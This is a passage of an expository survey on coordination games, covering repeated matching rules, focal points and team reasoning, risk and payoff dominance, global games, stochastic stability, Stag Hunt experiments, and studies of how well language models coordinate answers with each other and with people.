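The errors behind such mistakes can be tiny, since the three prizes differ by at most 0.2. They matter only because they can change which colour a player thinks is best. If both players can read the exact prizes on a screen, and each knows that the other can, they have no reason in this model to settle for red. Tewolde and colleagues leave a general theory of approximate symmetry to future work.

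### How repetition breaks the symmetry

If the players can try again after a mismatch, they can use their earlier choices to distinguish actions that were alike at the start. Suppose two players have two actions each and play until they match, seeing each other's choice after every round. If they choose at random each time, they match with probability 1/2 per round. The expected number of rounds T, including the final one, satisfies T = 1 + T/2, so T = 2.

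No rule that ignores names can be faster than tossing coins. After a mismatch, each player can either repeat their own action or switch to the other's. The players' situations are mirror images, so under such a rule both switch with the same probability s. They match if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability 2s(1 − s). This is at most 1/2, which is the chance they get by tossing coins. There is no limit to how long coin tossing might take, but the chance of ten mismatches in a row is less than one in a thousand.

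With three actions the players can match sooner, because a mismatch leaves exactly one action that neither has tried. Haller and Crawford's rule is to choose at random in the first round, repeat the action if it matches, and otherwise choose the untried one. The players match in the first round with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second, so the expected number of rounds is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3.

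Kuusisto and Rönnholm compare this with a rule they call wait-or-move. After a mismatch, each player chooses with equal probability between their own first action and the other player's. The players then need two more rounds on average, so with three actions the expected total is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 7/3 rounds. With n actions it is 3 − 2/n rounds, which is always less than three.

Their results for up to seven actions are as follows:

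| Actions | Expected rounds if both always choose at random | Expected rounds under the fastest rule | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | no guarantee possible |
| 3 | 3 | 5/3 (about 1.67) | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5/2 (2.5) | no guarantee possible |
| 5 | 5 | 7/3 (about 2.33) | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 8/3 (about 2.67) | no guarantee possible |
| 7 | 7 | 19/7 (about 2.71) | 4 |

The players can be guaranteed to match eventually only if the number of actions is odd. If both keep choosing untried actions, each mismatch uses up two of them. With an odd number, unless they match sooner, one untried action will eventually remain and both will choose it. With an even number, they may run out of untried actions without matching.

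Repetition also weakens the case for red in the colour game. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the players can reach a long-run average of 12 by choosing at random among yellow, blue and green in the first round and then using a version of wait-or-move. They would coordinate sooner if both switched to the untried 12-point colour after a mismatch. Each player would then expect 4 in the first round and get 12 in every later round, for an expected total of 12T − 8 over T rounds. If they play at least five rounds, this is more than the 10T they would get by always choosing red.

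Players may thus accept a lower payoff at first to coordinate later. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, they even play dominated strategies in early rounds, hoping to set a useful precedent.

### What remains arbitrary after the first match

If the game continues after the first match, the players also need a rule for what to do next. With two actions, they can both repeat the actions that matched or both switch every round. Either rule keeps them matched if both follow it, but they stop matching if one repeats and the other switches.

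Bhaskar shows that choosing between the two rules is the original coordination problem again. Suppose the players play twice for a prize of 1 each time, and randomise again in the second round if they miss each other in the first. They match in the first round with probability 1/2. If they follow the same rule after a match, they match in the second round with probability 3/4, and each expects 1.25 in total (not 1.5, as Bhaskar prints). If they follow different rules, they match in the second round with probability 1/4, and each expects 0.75. If each player picks a rule at random, the average is 1, which is what they would get by ignoring the first round. A slight conflict of interest would favour one of the rules, as it did in repeated Battle of the Sexes, but pure coordination has no such conflict.

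With three actions, this ambiguity disappears. A match distinguishes one action but leaves the other two alike, so the players can be certain of matching again only if they repeat that action. Goyal and Janssen therefore accept that rational players could learn to coordinate in this case, if each is willing to do their part in the plan that is best for both. They find that the best plan is also unique with five actions if the players care little enough about later rounds, but not with two, four, or six or more.

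Kuusisto and Rönnholm find, more favourably, that the fastest rule is unique for every number of actions except four. Their games end at the first match, so the players never have to decide how to continue. They suggest that rational players should adopt the unique fastest rule, but the players would still have to agree on what "fastest" means. For example, with seven actions, wait-or-move has the lowest average, about 2.71 rounds, but could go on indefinitely, while the only rule that guarantees a match within four rounds takes three on average.

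A long record of matches does not remove the ambiguity either. Ten meetings in a row at the first place fit both the rule "always go to the first place" and the rule "go there ten times, then switch". Goyal and Janssen argue that a precedent gives a player a reason to follow it only if that player expects the other to follow it too.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict each other's play, provided that their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Goyal and Janssen object that this condition already assumes a kind of convention, because the players must start with suitable beliefs. Suppose the row player is certain that the column player, who always goes to the second place, will eventually switch to the first. If the row player always thinks there is a 2/3 chance of a switch in the next round,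 the row player will keep going to the first place. If the column player reasons the same way about the row player, they will never meet. Even when the condition holds, the players may end up choosing at random in every round, since that is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

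## How labels and shared salience let players coordinate

In a pure coordination game, players who cannot tell the actions apart can match only by chance. The payoff matrix leaves out the names of the actions, but those names can make one option stand out to both players.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling described such options, now known as focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He gave a few dozen people puzzles in which they had to match an unseen partner's answer. When the choice was heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to name any positive number, about two-fifths said 1. He also asked where they would go to meet someone in New York City with no agreed place, and most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The participants lived around New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York run to Grand Central, so people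 from elsewhere might have chosen differently.

Researchers usually measure success by the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random gave the same answer. If m_j of n people gave answer j, the index is

Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For Schelling's coin it is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random choice.

It is less clear why a rational player should choose the option that stands out. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that each player has a reason to choose it only if they expect the other to do so. Theories of focal points therefore have to explain where that expectation comes from.

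### Convention and precedent

Shared salience can come from the past. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the left. Nearly everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. Another regularity would have worked as well if people had followed it, and all of this is common knowledge.

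Lewis required the outcome to be what he called a coordination equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. In a coordination equilibrium, no player would have been better off if any one player, whether themselves or someone else, had acted differently. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test because each player would have been better off if the other had cooperated.

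One of his examples is a telephone call that cuts off partway through. If both people call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the original caller called back. The two people have to act differently, but they can follow the same rule because "original caller" describes only one of them.

Lewis held that precedent works by making one option stand out. But he recognised that a new situation resembles earlier ones in countless ways, so people can rely on precedent only if they tend to notice the same resemblances.

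### Choosing among descriptions

In the 1990s, Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden built labels into the formal theory. In Bacharach's variable-frame theory, a player's frame is the set of concepts they use to describe the options, and they can choose an option only by a description that uses those concepts. Someone who sees ten discs and notices no differences between them can only "pick a disc". Someone who notices that one is red and nine are blue can also "pick the red disc" or "pick a blue disc".

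If two players win by picking the same disc, their probabilities of winning are:

| | Pick any disc | Pick the red disc | Pick a blue disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick any disc** | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| **Pick the red disc** | 1/10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pick a blue disc** | 1/10 | 0 | 1/9 |

The original 10 × 10 game had ten equally good pure equilibria. In the game of descriptions, the equilibrium in which both players pick the red disc is better than any other, so "pick the odd one out" is the best rule for the pair. The rule doesn't depend on either player liking red or expecting the other to like it, and with nine red discs and one blue, it would select the blue one.

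The rule also works if some players don't notice the colours. Suppose each player notices them with probability v and otherwise picks a disc at random. If everyone who notices picks red, a player who notices wins with probability v + (1 − v)/10 by picking red and (1 − v)/10 by picking a blue disc, so red is better whenever v is above zero.

The choice is harder when the rarest feature is easy to miss. Suppose two of the ten discs are red, which everyone notices, and one of the blue discs has a faint scratch. A player who sees the scratch assigns probability w to the other player having seen it too. If everyone who sees the scratch picks that disc, this player wins with probability w. If everyone ignores the scratch and picks a red disc, the player wins with probability 1/2. The scratch is therefore the better guide only if w is above 1/2.

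In Sugden's 1995 theory, players may describe the options differently. Each sees their own labels, which come from a random process, and uses a rule to choose based on those labels. If one rule would give the pair the highest expected payoff when both follow it, the theory recommends that rule to each of them. For example, two people trying to name the same number could both say the first one that comes to mind, but they would match more often if both named the smallest positive whole number.

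In this kind of thinking, known as team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other player will do?" The players still need a shared view of the problem. If one disc is red, one is green and eight are blue, there are two odd ones out, and the players must again choose between equally good options.

### Which symmetries a frame leaves

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Christoph Kuzmics connected frames with game symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (2013). In their approach, a frame determines which payoff symmetries remain once the players take the labels into account. A focal point must respect these remaining symmetries and be selected by a general norm that does not refer to the particular game.

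Without colours, the game with ten discs has 2 × 10! symmetries, about 7.3 million, since any reordering of the discs leaves the payoffs unchanged and the players can also swap places. A frame that includes colour removes every reordering that moves the red disc, which leaves 2 × 9!, or about 726,000. If both players pick red with probability r and otherwise pick a blue disc at random, they match with probability

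r² + (1 − r)²/9.

This is highest at r = 1, so a norm that selects the best outcome consistent with the remaining symmetries selects the red disc. In the earlier game with four colours, red stood out because it had a lower prize, whereas here the label makes it stand out without reducing the prize.

More detailed labels do not always help players coordinate. Suppose two players try to pick the same box from a row of five identical boxes. If they know only that they may be looking from opposite sides, one player's leftmost box may be the other's rightmost, so the middle box is the only one both can single out. If they know they are on the same side, they can describe all five boxes in the same way. This removes the symmetry between the boxes, but the first, middle and last are now all plausible choices. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two cases in *Tacit Coordination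 of Large Language Models*. If only one option is in a class by itself, it is the natural focal point, but if several are, the players also need to agree on which stands out most.

### Whether people guess or look for a rule

The theories describe three ways players might choose the same answer. With primary salience, players choose an answer that comes to mind. With secondary salience, they choose what they think will come to the other person's mind. With what Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden called Schelling salience, players look for a rule that would lead them to the same answer if both used it.

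*Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reports experiments with games whose equilibria differ only in their labels. In another 1994 paper, *The Nature of Salience*, the same economists compared two groups of about 90 people. One group answered open questions however they liked, and the other tried to give the same answer as an unseen partner. John was the most common boy's name in both groups, with 9% of answers in the first and 50% in the second. The most common number was 7 in the first group, with 11%, and 1 in the second, with 40%.

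The change from 7 to 1 is hard to explain by primary salience alone. People may have looked for a distinctive number, as Sugden's theory suggests, or they may have wrongly believed that others would name 1 without thinking. In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding a third task to picking and matching, in which participants guessed what someone else had picked. If people match by predicting each other's spontaneous picks, they should give similar answers when guessing and matching, but the answers can differ if people look for a good joint rule.

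The experiments took place in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 multiple-choice questions in each. Aharon and colleagues give the average coordination indices, multiplied by the number of options so that random choice scores 1:

| Task | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any option | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Guess another person's pick | 1.27 | 1.98 |
| Match another person | 1.85 | 2.18 |

In Amsterdam, people agreed far more often when trying to match than when guessing, which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham, they agreed about as often in both tasks, which fits the theory that people predict one another's picks. One Nottingham question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Ontario stands out as the only one outside the United States, but most people chose Florida both when guessing and when matching. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends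 on the context.

A simpler explanation is that players assume their partner picks at random and choose the best reply. This can explain how players coordinate when one match has a higher payoff than the others, but not when all matches have the same payoff. Bardsley and Ule (*Focal points revisited*, 2017) compared this explanation with team reasoning and found that team reasoning fitted their results better.

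### When the payoffs are slightly unequal

In the label experiments described so far, the players had no reason to disagree about where to match. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008), examines what happens when they do. In one of its games, two players chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. When matching on either label paid each player $5, 76% chose X, so two players paired at random would match 64% of the time.

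The economists then added ten cents to one player's payoff from matching on X and ten cents to the other's from matching on Y. The expected match rate fell to 38%, below the 50% that coin tosses would give. It was 46% when the difference was one dollar and 47% when it was five dollars.

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, most players chose the option that was better for their partner. Of the players who earned more on Y, 78% chose X, while only 28% of those who earned more on X did so. Crawford and colleagues explain this with a model in which players expect their partners to tend to choose the option that pays the partner more. Suppose a player thinks the partner will do this with probability 0.53. Choosing the partner's favourite then pays 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 on average, and choosing one's own pays 0.47 × $5.10 ≈ $2.40, so the player chooses the partner's favourite. If the player's own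 favourite pays $6 instead, choosing it pays 0.47 × $6 = $2.82 on average, so the player chooses that. In either case, two players who reason this way choose different options and fail to coordinate.

This is a reason not to treat a nearly symmetric game as symmetric. The ten-cent difference hardly changes the equilibria. Both pure equilibria remain, and in the mixed one each player's probability of choosing their partner's favourite moves only from 0.5 to about 0.495. But the difference gives players a second way to describe the options, as "my favourite" and "yours". If both players then follow the same rule, such as choosing their own favourite, they choose different options, as in Battle of the Sexes. When payoffs were exactly equal, X and Y differed only in their labels.

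Real payoffs are rarely exactly equal, so experiments on pure coordination probably overstate how well labels work elsewhere. But this may depend on how the game is presented. Andrea Isoni and colleagues later asked pairs to divide discs on a table without communicating, and the positions of the discs helped players coordinate even when one would get more than the other.

### Language models matching one another

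Researchers have recently given similar tasks to large language models. The forum post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a test in which five models from different companies tried to match one another's answers to 75 prompts. On average, any two models gave the same answer about 43% of the time. All five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. A reader objected that the matches could come from shared bias rather than reasoning about the other models. The author replied that the models' written reasoning mentioned the other players, but agreed that the test lacked a baseline in which the models were not trying to match.

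Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, included that baseline. They asked 301 people in the United States and 16 models to name a city, a flower, a number and nine other things. The instructions were to give any valid answer, to match another participant of the same type, or to differ from one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction. The average probabilities of giving the same answer were:

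| Pair | Any answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairings | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies matched more than twice as often as people, but most of that success was already present when they weren't trying to match. Ballestero and colleagues point out that two copies of a deterministic program always match if they have the same input, so a high match rate need not involve any idea of salience. For some models, trying to match even lowered the rate. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time when giving any answer and 79% when trying to match.

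Evidence also suggests that the models did more than repeat their habits. They chose the number 1 about 6% of the time when any number would do, but 79% of the time when they had to match. Their most common choice of city also changed, from Tokyo to Paris. The overall baseline of 58% may be too high, because only the prompts for matching and differing told the models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the baseline for 14 of the models, agreement between copies fell to 45%. Those models averaged about 73% when trying to match.

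The habits that help copies match make it harder for them to differ. When copies were asked to list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, they coincided only 12% of the time, so a lack of alternatives does not explain the 27%. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar contrast in payoff tables. They told each model that it was playing a copy of itself, and rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination. Several smaller models did well when the copies had to match but came close to the worst possible result when they had to differ. Two more capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well at both, so not all language models have this weakness.

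### Whether models and people find the same things salient

None of these studies directly reports how often a model matches a person on a label task, but Ballestero and colleagues list the most common answers from people and from models. Multiplying the two shares for each answer that appears on both lists, and averaging over the 12 questions, gives a match rate of about 30%. That is close to the 31% for two people and well below the 52% for two models. This estimate is rough because the people expected to play with another person and the models with another model.

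People and models sometimes choose very differently. When trying to match, 73% of people chose the letter A, while the models split almost evenly between E and A. Most models chose Toyota as a car manufacturer, but people most often chose Ford. People most often chose November as the month, probably because they took part on 24 November, whereas the models mostly chose January.

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. As a group, seven of the larger models matched about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from a single family agreed more. On the Nottingham questions, the larger Llama models scored 2.50 and the larger Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people. More reasoning did not reliably help. One model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option, even though the options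 were in random order.

Models that score highly with each other do not necessarily match people. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to favour an option unlike the others, nearly all of them chose Ontario from the list of places, while people had mostly chosen Florida. But when told that they and their partner were from Nottingham, the models nearly always chose Saturday night on a question about times of the week, as most people had.

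People may also be harder to coordinate with when they know that a language model is involved. In a study by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 2,905 people played several games, and ChatGPT sometimes decided on another participant's behalf. In the coordination game, 69% made the most common choice when a person decided for the other side, compared with 60% when ChatGPT did.

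Shared training data plausibly explains much of the agreement between models. Companies train on similar text, and even when they are not trying to match, models from different companies agree far more than people do. Copies of the same model also share exact parameters and later tuning, which may explain why they agree more than different models do. Sinishaw and colleagues suspect that training data or tuning matters more than size, since larger models in their tests did not consistently do better. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different data, so they don't show how much of the agreement comes from the data.

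## Choosing between equilibria that are not equally good

In the Stag Hunt and Hi-Lo, unlike in pure coordination games, one equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff than any other, so both have a reason to prefer it. But a player who aims for it gets that payoff only if the other player also aims for it. Game theorists have therefore compared equilibria by both payoff and risk.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

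One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives both players a higher payoff. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare, so the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant. Risk dominance, which Harsanyi and Selten introduced in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, depends on how much each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium.

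Take a game with two actions per player and two strict equilibria, one where both choose their first action and one where both choose their second. The first equilibrium risk-dominates the second if

(a_11 − a_21)(b_11 − b_12) > (a_22 − a_12)(b_22 − b_21).

The left side is the product of the two players' losses from leaving the first equilibrium, and the right side is the corresponding product for the second. If the products are equal, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

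In a symmetric game with A = [a b; c d], each player loses a − c by leaving the first equilibrium and d − b by leaving the second. The products of the two players' losses are (a − c)² and (d − b)², so we need only compare a − c with d − b, the two entries of the reduced matrix described earlier. The first equilibrium is risk-dominant exactly when the first action is the better reply to an opponent who plays each action with probability 1/2.

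| Game | Losses from leaving the first equilibrium (row, column) | Losses from leaving the second (row, column) | Products | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1 and 9 | stag | hare |
| Hi-Lo | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 4 and 1 | high | high |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2 and 2 | neither | neither |
| Nash's example | 5, 6 | 3, 2 | 30 and 6 | neither | first |

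The two criteria select different equilibria in the Stag Hunt. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is a best response only if p is at least 3/4. A hunter who is 70% sure that the other will hunt stag still does better on average by hunting hare.

The last row is Nash's unsolvable game, with A = [1 −1; −4 2] and B = [2 −4; −1 1]. The players prefer different equilibria, so payoff dominance cannot choose between them. Risk dominance favours the first equilibrium, with a product of 30 against 6, which agrees with the tendency Nash reported from empirical tests. The first action is the row player's best response if the column player chooses their first action with probability above 3/8, and it is the column player's best response if the row player chooses their first action with probability above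 1/4. These thresholds add up to less than 1, which for games of this kind is equivalent to the first equilibrium having the larger product.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes a bet that illustrates the case against relying on payoff dominance alone. A person who takes the bet wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both gain if both accept, but accepting is worthwhile for a risk-neutral person only if the other accepts with probability above 0.9. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk beforehand.

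### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

For games with two actions per player, Harsanyi and Selten showed that risk dominance is the only comparison that meets four conditions:

- One equilibrium dominates the other, or the two tie.
- They tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, as in Battle of the Sexes after renaming.
- The comparison depends only on the players' best responses.
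- If an equilibrium dominates or ties, it dominates after a change that only raises one player's payoff from it.

The third condition explains why risk dominance and payoff dominance can conflict. As shown earlier, the Stag Hunt has the same best responses as a Hi-Lo game where matching on hare is better. Hare is risk-dominant in both games, but the payoff-dominant action is stag in the Stag Hunt and hare in the Hi-Lo game.

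For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance through an imagined process in which players form expectations about each other. In the Stag Hunt, each hunter at first assigns some probability z to the other hunting stag and plans a best response. An observer who doesn't know z treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Since a hunter chooses stag only if z is above 3/4, the observer expects stag with probability 1/4. The hunters then adopt this expectation, and the best response to it is hare. Both choosing hare is an equilibrium, so the process stops there. In other games, these best responses may not form an equilibrium, and a "tracing procedure" then gradually replaces the initial expectations with the other players' actual plans until the plans form one. Risk dominance defined this way can be circular, with one equilibrium dominating a second, the second a third,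 and the third the first.

Harsanyi and Selten developed risk dominance but gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects stag. They assumed that rational players could rely on each other to pursue an outcome that was better for both. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking may not help the hunters coordinate on stag. His argument challenges an obvious defence of the assumption, that the hunters would agree on stag if they could talk and can work this out without talking. Suppose a hare is worth 3 to a hunter whose partner goes after the stag but only 2 if both hunt hares. Even a hunter who intends to catch a hare then wants the other to go for the stag, and so has a reason to promise to hunt stag too. The partner therefore learns nothing from the promise about what the hunter will do.

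Harsanyi and Selten discussed this argument in a postscript to their book. They concluded that players will not reliably reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance is part of their idea of rationality from the start. Including it keeps the theory consistent but assumes the trust that the hunters need. Harsanyi later abandoned the priority of payoff dominance. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) proposes a replacement theory that measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. It uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge and selects the most probable one, without directly comparing the equilibria's payoffs.

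### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Carlsson and van Damme derived risk dominance from the players' uncertainty about the payoffs, in models they called global games. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare is worth x. The hunters at first consider every value of x in a range from below 0 to above 4 equally likely. Each then makes a separate estimate of x with a small random error.

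A hunter whose estimate is above 4 will choose hare whatever the other does. Suppose the hunters have worked out that neither will choose stag with an estimate above some cutoff k. A hunter whose estimate is exactly k thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. The other therefore chooses stag with probability at most 1/2, so stag yields at most 2 on average. Hare yields k on average, so if k is above 2, hare is better at k and also slightly below it. The cutoff can therefore be lowered, and repeating the argument brings it down to 2.

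The same reasoning applies from the other end. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 does better with stag whatever the other does, and repeating the argument extends the range where hunters choose stag up to 2. So each hunter chooses stag if their estimate is below 2 and hare if it is above 2. Risk dominance also switches from stag to hare at x = 2, since a player who deviates alone loses 4 − x at the stag equilibrium and x at the hare equilibrium. In the example Stag Hunt x is 3, so both choose hare.

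The result holds however small the errors are. Suppose estimates are never wrong by more than 0.01. A hunter who estimates x at 3 knows that hare is worth less than 4, but the other hunter's estimate might be as high as 3.02. A hunter with that estimate cannot rule out that the first hunter's is as high as 3.04, and after about fifty such steps the chain reaches estimates at which hare is better whatever the other hunter does. So although both hunters know x almost exactly, it is never common knowledge that stag could be the better choice.

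The kind of uncertainty determines which equilibrium survives. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each, independently, have a small probability ε of coming across an especially tempting hare. If a tempted hunter always leaves the stag and an ordinary hare is worth 3, an untempted hunter still does best by staying as long as 4(1 − ε) ≥ 3, so the stag equilibrium survives for any ε up to 1/4. This uncertainty resembles that in Harsanyi's purification argument, which supports nearly every equilibrium and so cannot select one. In a global game, by contrast, both hunters estimate the same x, so each hunter's estimate gives information about the other's. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right model depends on the situation.

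The argument also needs each action to be dominant for some payoffs that the players consider possible. If they knew from the start that a hare was worth between 2.5 and 3.5, neither action would be dominant at any possible value, and the reasoning could not start. With more than two players, the argument no longer agrees with risk dominance. If three hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag, small errors about x lead them to cooperate only if a hare is worth less than a third of a share in the stag. Under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, the cutoff is about 38% of a share.

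*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) gives a condition under which a lack of common knowledge leaves a single equilibrium in two-player games with more than two actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever the other plays their part with probability at least p. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare is p-dominant for any p above 1/4, and hunting stag only for p above 3/4. A p-dominant equilibrium is the only one to survive if p is below a number that depends only on the structure of the players' information. Honda notes that several other selection methods also pick a 1/2-dominant equilibrium, but a game with three or more actions may not have one.

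An experiment in Frydman and Nunnari's *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* supports part of this account. In their model, players make small errors in judging values, even when the numbers are in front of them, and these errors leave only one equilibrium. As the model predicts, how often people coordinated depended on the public information they received and on the distribution it came from. Frydman and Nunnari attribute about half of the noise in people's choices to such errors.

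### Rare mistakes in a population

Also in 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, derived risk dominance for people who reason very little. Suppose 100 people play the Stag Hunt repeatedly with random partners. In each period everyone chooses the best response to the previous period's choices, but occasionally someone picks the other action by mistake.

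If everyone hunts stag, more than 25 people must make a mistake in the same period before hare becomes the best response. If everyone hunts hare, more than 75 must do so before stag becomes the best response. When each mistake has a small probability ε, the first event has probability roughly ε²⁶ and the second roughly ε⁷⁶. The second is far less likely, and as ε approaches 0, the share of time the population spends hunting hare approaches 100%. Young calls a state stochastically stable if its share of the time stays positive in this limit.

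The prediction concerns the very long run. If each person makes a mistake 1% of the time, at least 26 people out of 100 will make one in the same period about once every 3 × 10²⁸ periods. A population that starts out hunting stag would in practice keep hunting it. Hansen and Kaarbøe (1998), in *Equilibrium Selection and the Rate of Convergence in Coordination Games*, note that the approach is commonly criticised for this slowness.

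They also show that the selection can depend on small details of how people interact. In their model, everyone plays at once and wants to match the population's average choice, which often falls between two available actions. With five actions, the middle one is stochastically stable if people round the average to the nearest action. If they round up a little more often, the fourth action is stable too, and further changes to the rounding can select any of the five. When the rounding is lopsided enough, even a large population reaches the selected equilibrium quickly.

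Another weakness is the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that almost any equilibrium can be selected if the probability of a mistake depends on what the population is doing. Suppose people hunting stag are more careful and make mistakes with probability ε⁴ instead of ε. The probability of leaving the stag equilibrium is then roughly ε¹⁰⁴, which is smaller than ε⁷⁶, and stag becomes the stable choice. So the method favours the risk-dominant equilibrium only if people have no systematic reason to be more careful in one equilibrium than in the other.

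### Why choose high in Hi-Lo?

In Hi-Lo, payoff dominance, risk dominance and stochastic stability all favour high. Almost anyone would say that high is the sensible choice, but this is hard to derive from the assumption that each player gives a best response. Low is the best response to low, so, as in pure coordination, a player can justify either action by expecting the other to choose it. Brandl and Brandt's conditions do not rule out low either.

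One answer is the team reasoning that Sugden and Bacharach applied to labels. In Hi-Lo, the players do best if both choose high, so a player who asks "what should we do?" does not first have to predict what the other will do. The difficulty is explaining why an individual should reason this way. Sugden held that people have reason to act as members of a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, so each player again needs an expectation about the other.

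Under team reasoning, players should also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the team wants the highest total payoff, even though defecting is dominant. Someone who accepts team reasoning in Hi-Lo must therefore say when it applies. Bacharach thought this depended on how people see the situation, and allowed for players to be unsure whether others see it the same way.

The Stag Hunt shows what difference such uncertainty makes. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability ω and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, the average payoff per player is

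4ω² + 3ω(1 − ω) + 3(1 − ω)² = 3 + ω(4ω − 3).

For this to be more than the 3 they would get from hunting hare, ω must be above 3/4. So even players who want what is best for the pair need to be at least as confident in each other as ordinary players do.

Level-k models can explain why players choose high without treating them as a team. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. Against random choice, high yields 1 on average and low yields 1/2, so level-1 players choose high and all higher levels follow. In the Stag Hunt, stag yields 2 against random choice and hare yields 3, so everyone above level 0 hunts hare. In a symmetric coordination game with two actions, players above level 0 always choose the risk-dominant action.

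The explanation depends on what level-0 players do. If they chose high less than a third of the time, perhaps because low came first on the page, every higher level would choose low. Level-k players are also wrong about each other, since each assumes the other reasons one step less. The models may describe how people choose, but they do not show that two players who know they are equally rational should choose high.

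The two theories make different predictions in the earlier game, where three colours are worth 12 and red is worth 10. If the other player chooses at random, a 12-point colour earns 3 on average and red earns 2.5, so a level-1 player picks a 12-point colour. A team reasoner who cannot tell the three 12-point colours apart picks red. No single theory has fitted all the experiments, and how people reason may vary with the game. Crawford and colleagues, and Bardsley and colleagues, suggested that people are less inclined to use team reasoning when they disagree about the best equilibrium or when it gives them unequal payoffs, and later experiments have supported this.

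People do not always choose the action that payoff dominance and risk dominance both favour. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a game with two actions per player and two strict equilibria, one of which is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Only half of the participants chose the action for that equilibrium.

### Stag Hunts in the laboratory

Russell Cooper and colleagues ran the first Stag Hunt experiment in 1992, with 30 people who played 22 rounds against changing partners. Hare was risk-dominant, and stag was a best response only if the other player chose it with probability at least 4/5. Without communication, players overwhelmingly chose hare. When both players could first send a message about their plans, most pairs reached the stag equilibrium. This does not directly contradict Aumann, because hare paid the same whatever the other player did, so a hare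 hunter had nothing to gain by promising to hunt stag.

In 2001 Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested whether the size of the incentives matters when the best responses stay the same. They used three games in which stag is a best response only if the other player chooses it with probability at least 4/5. In each game, eight groups of eight people played 75 rounds with randomly changing partners.

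All three games therefore have the same risk-dominant equilibrium and the same mixed equilibrium, but a wrong choice costs more in some than in others. If 60% of the others hunt stag, choosing stag instead of hare costs 3 on average in the first game below, 5 in the second and 10 in the third. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, report how many people chose stag early on:

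| Row player's payoffs, stag first | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| [45 0; 42 12] | 75% | 71% |
| [45 0; 40 20] | 70% | 55% |
| [45 0; 35 40] | 53% | 31% |

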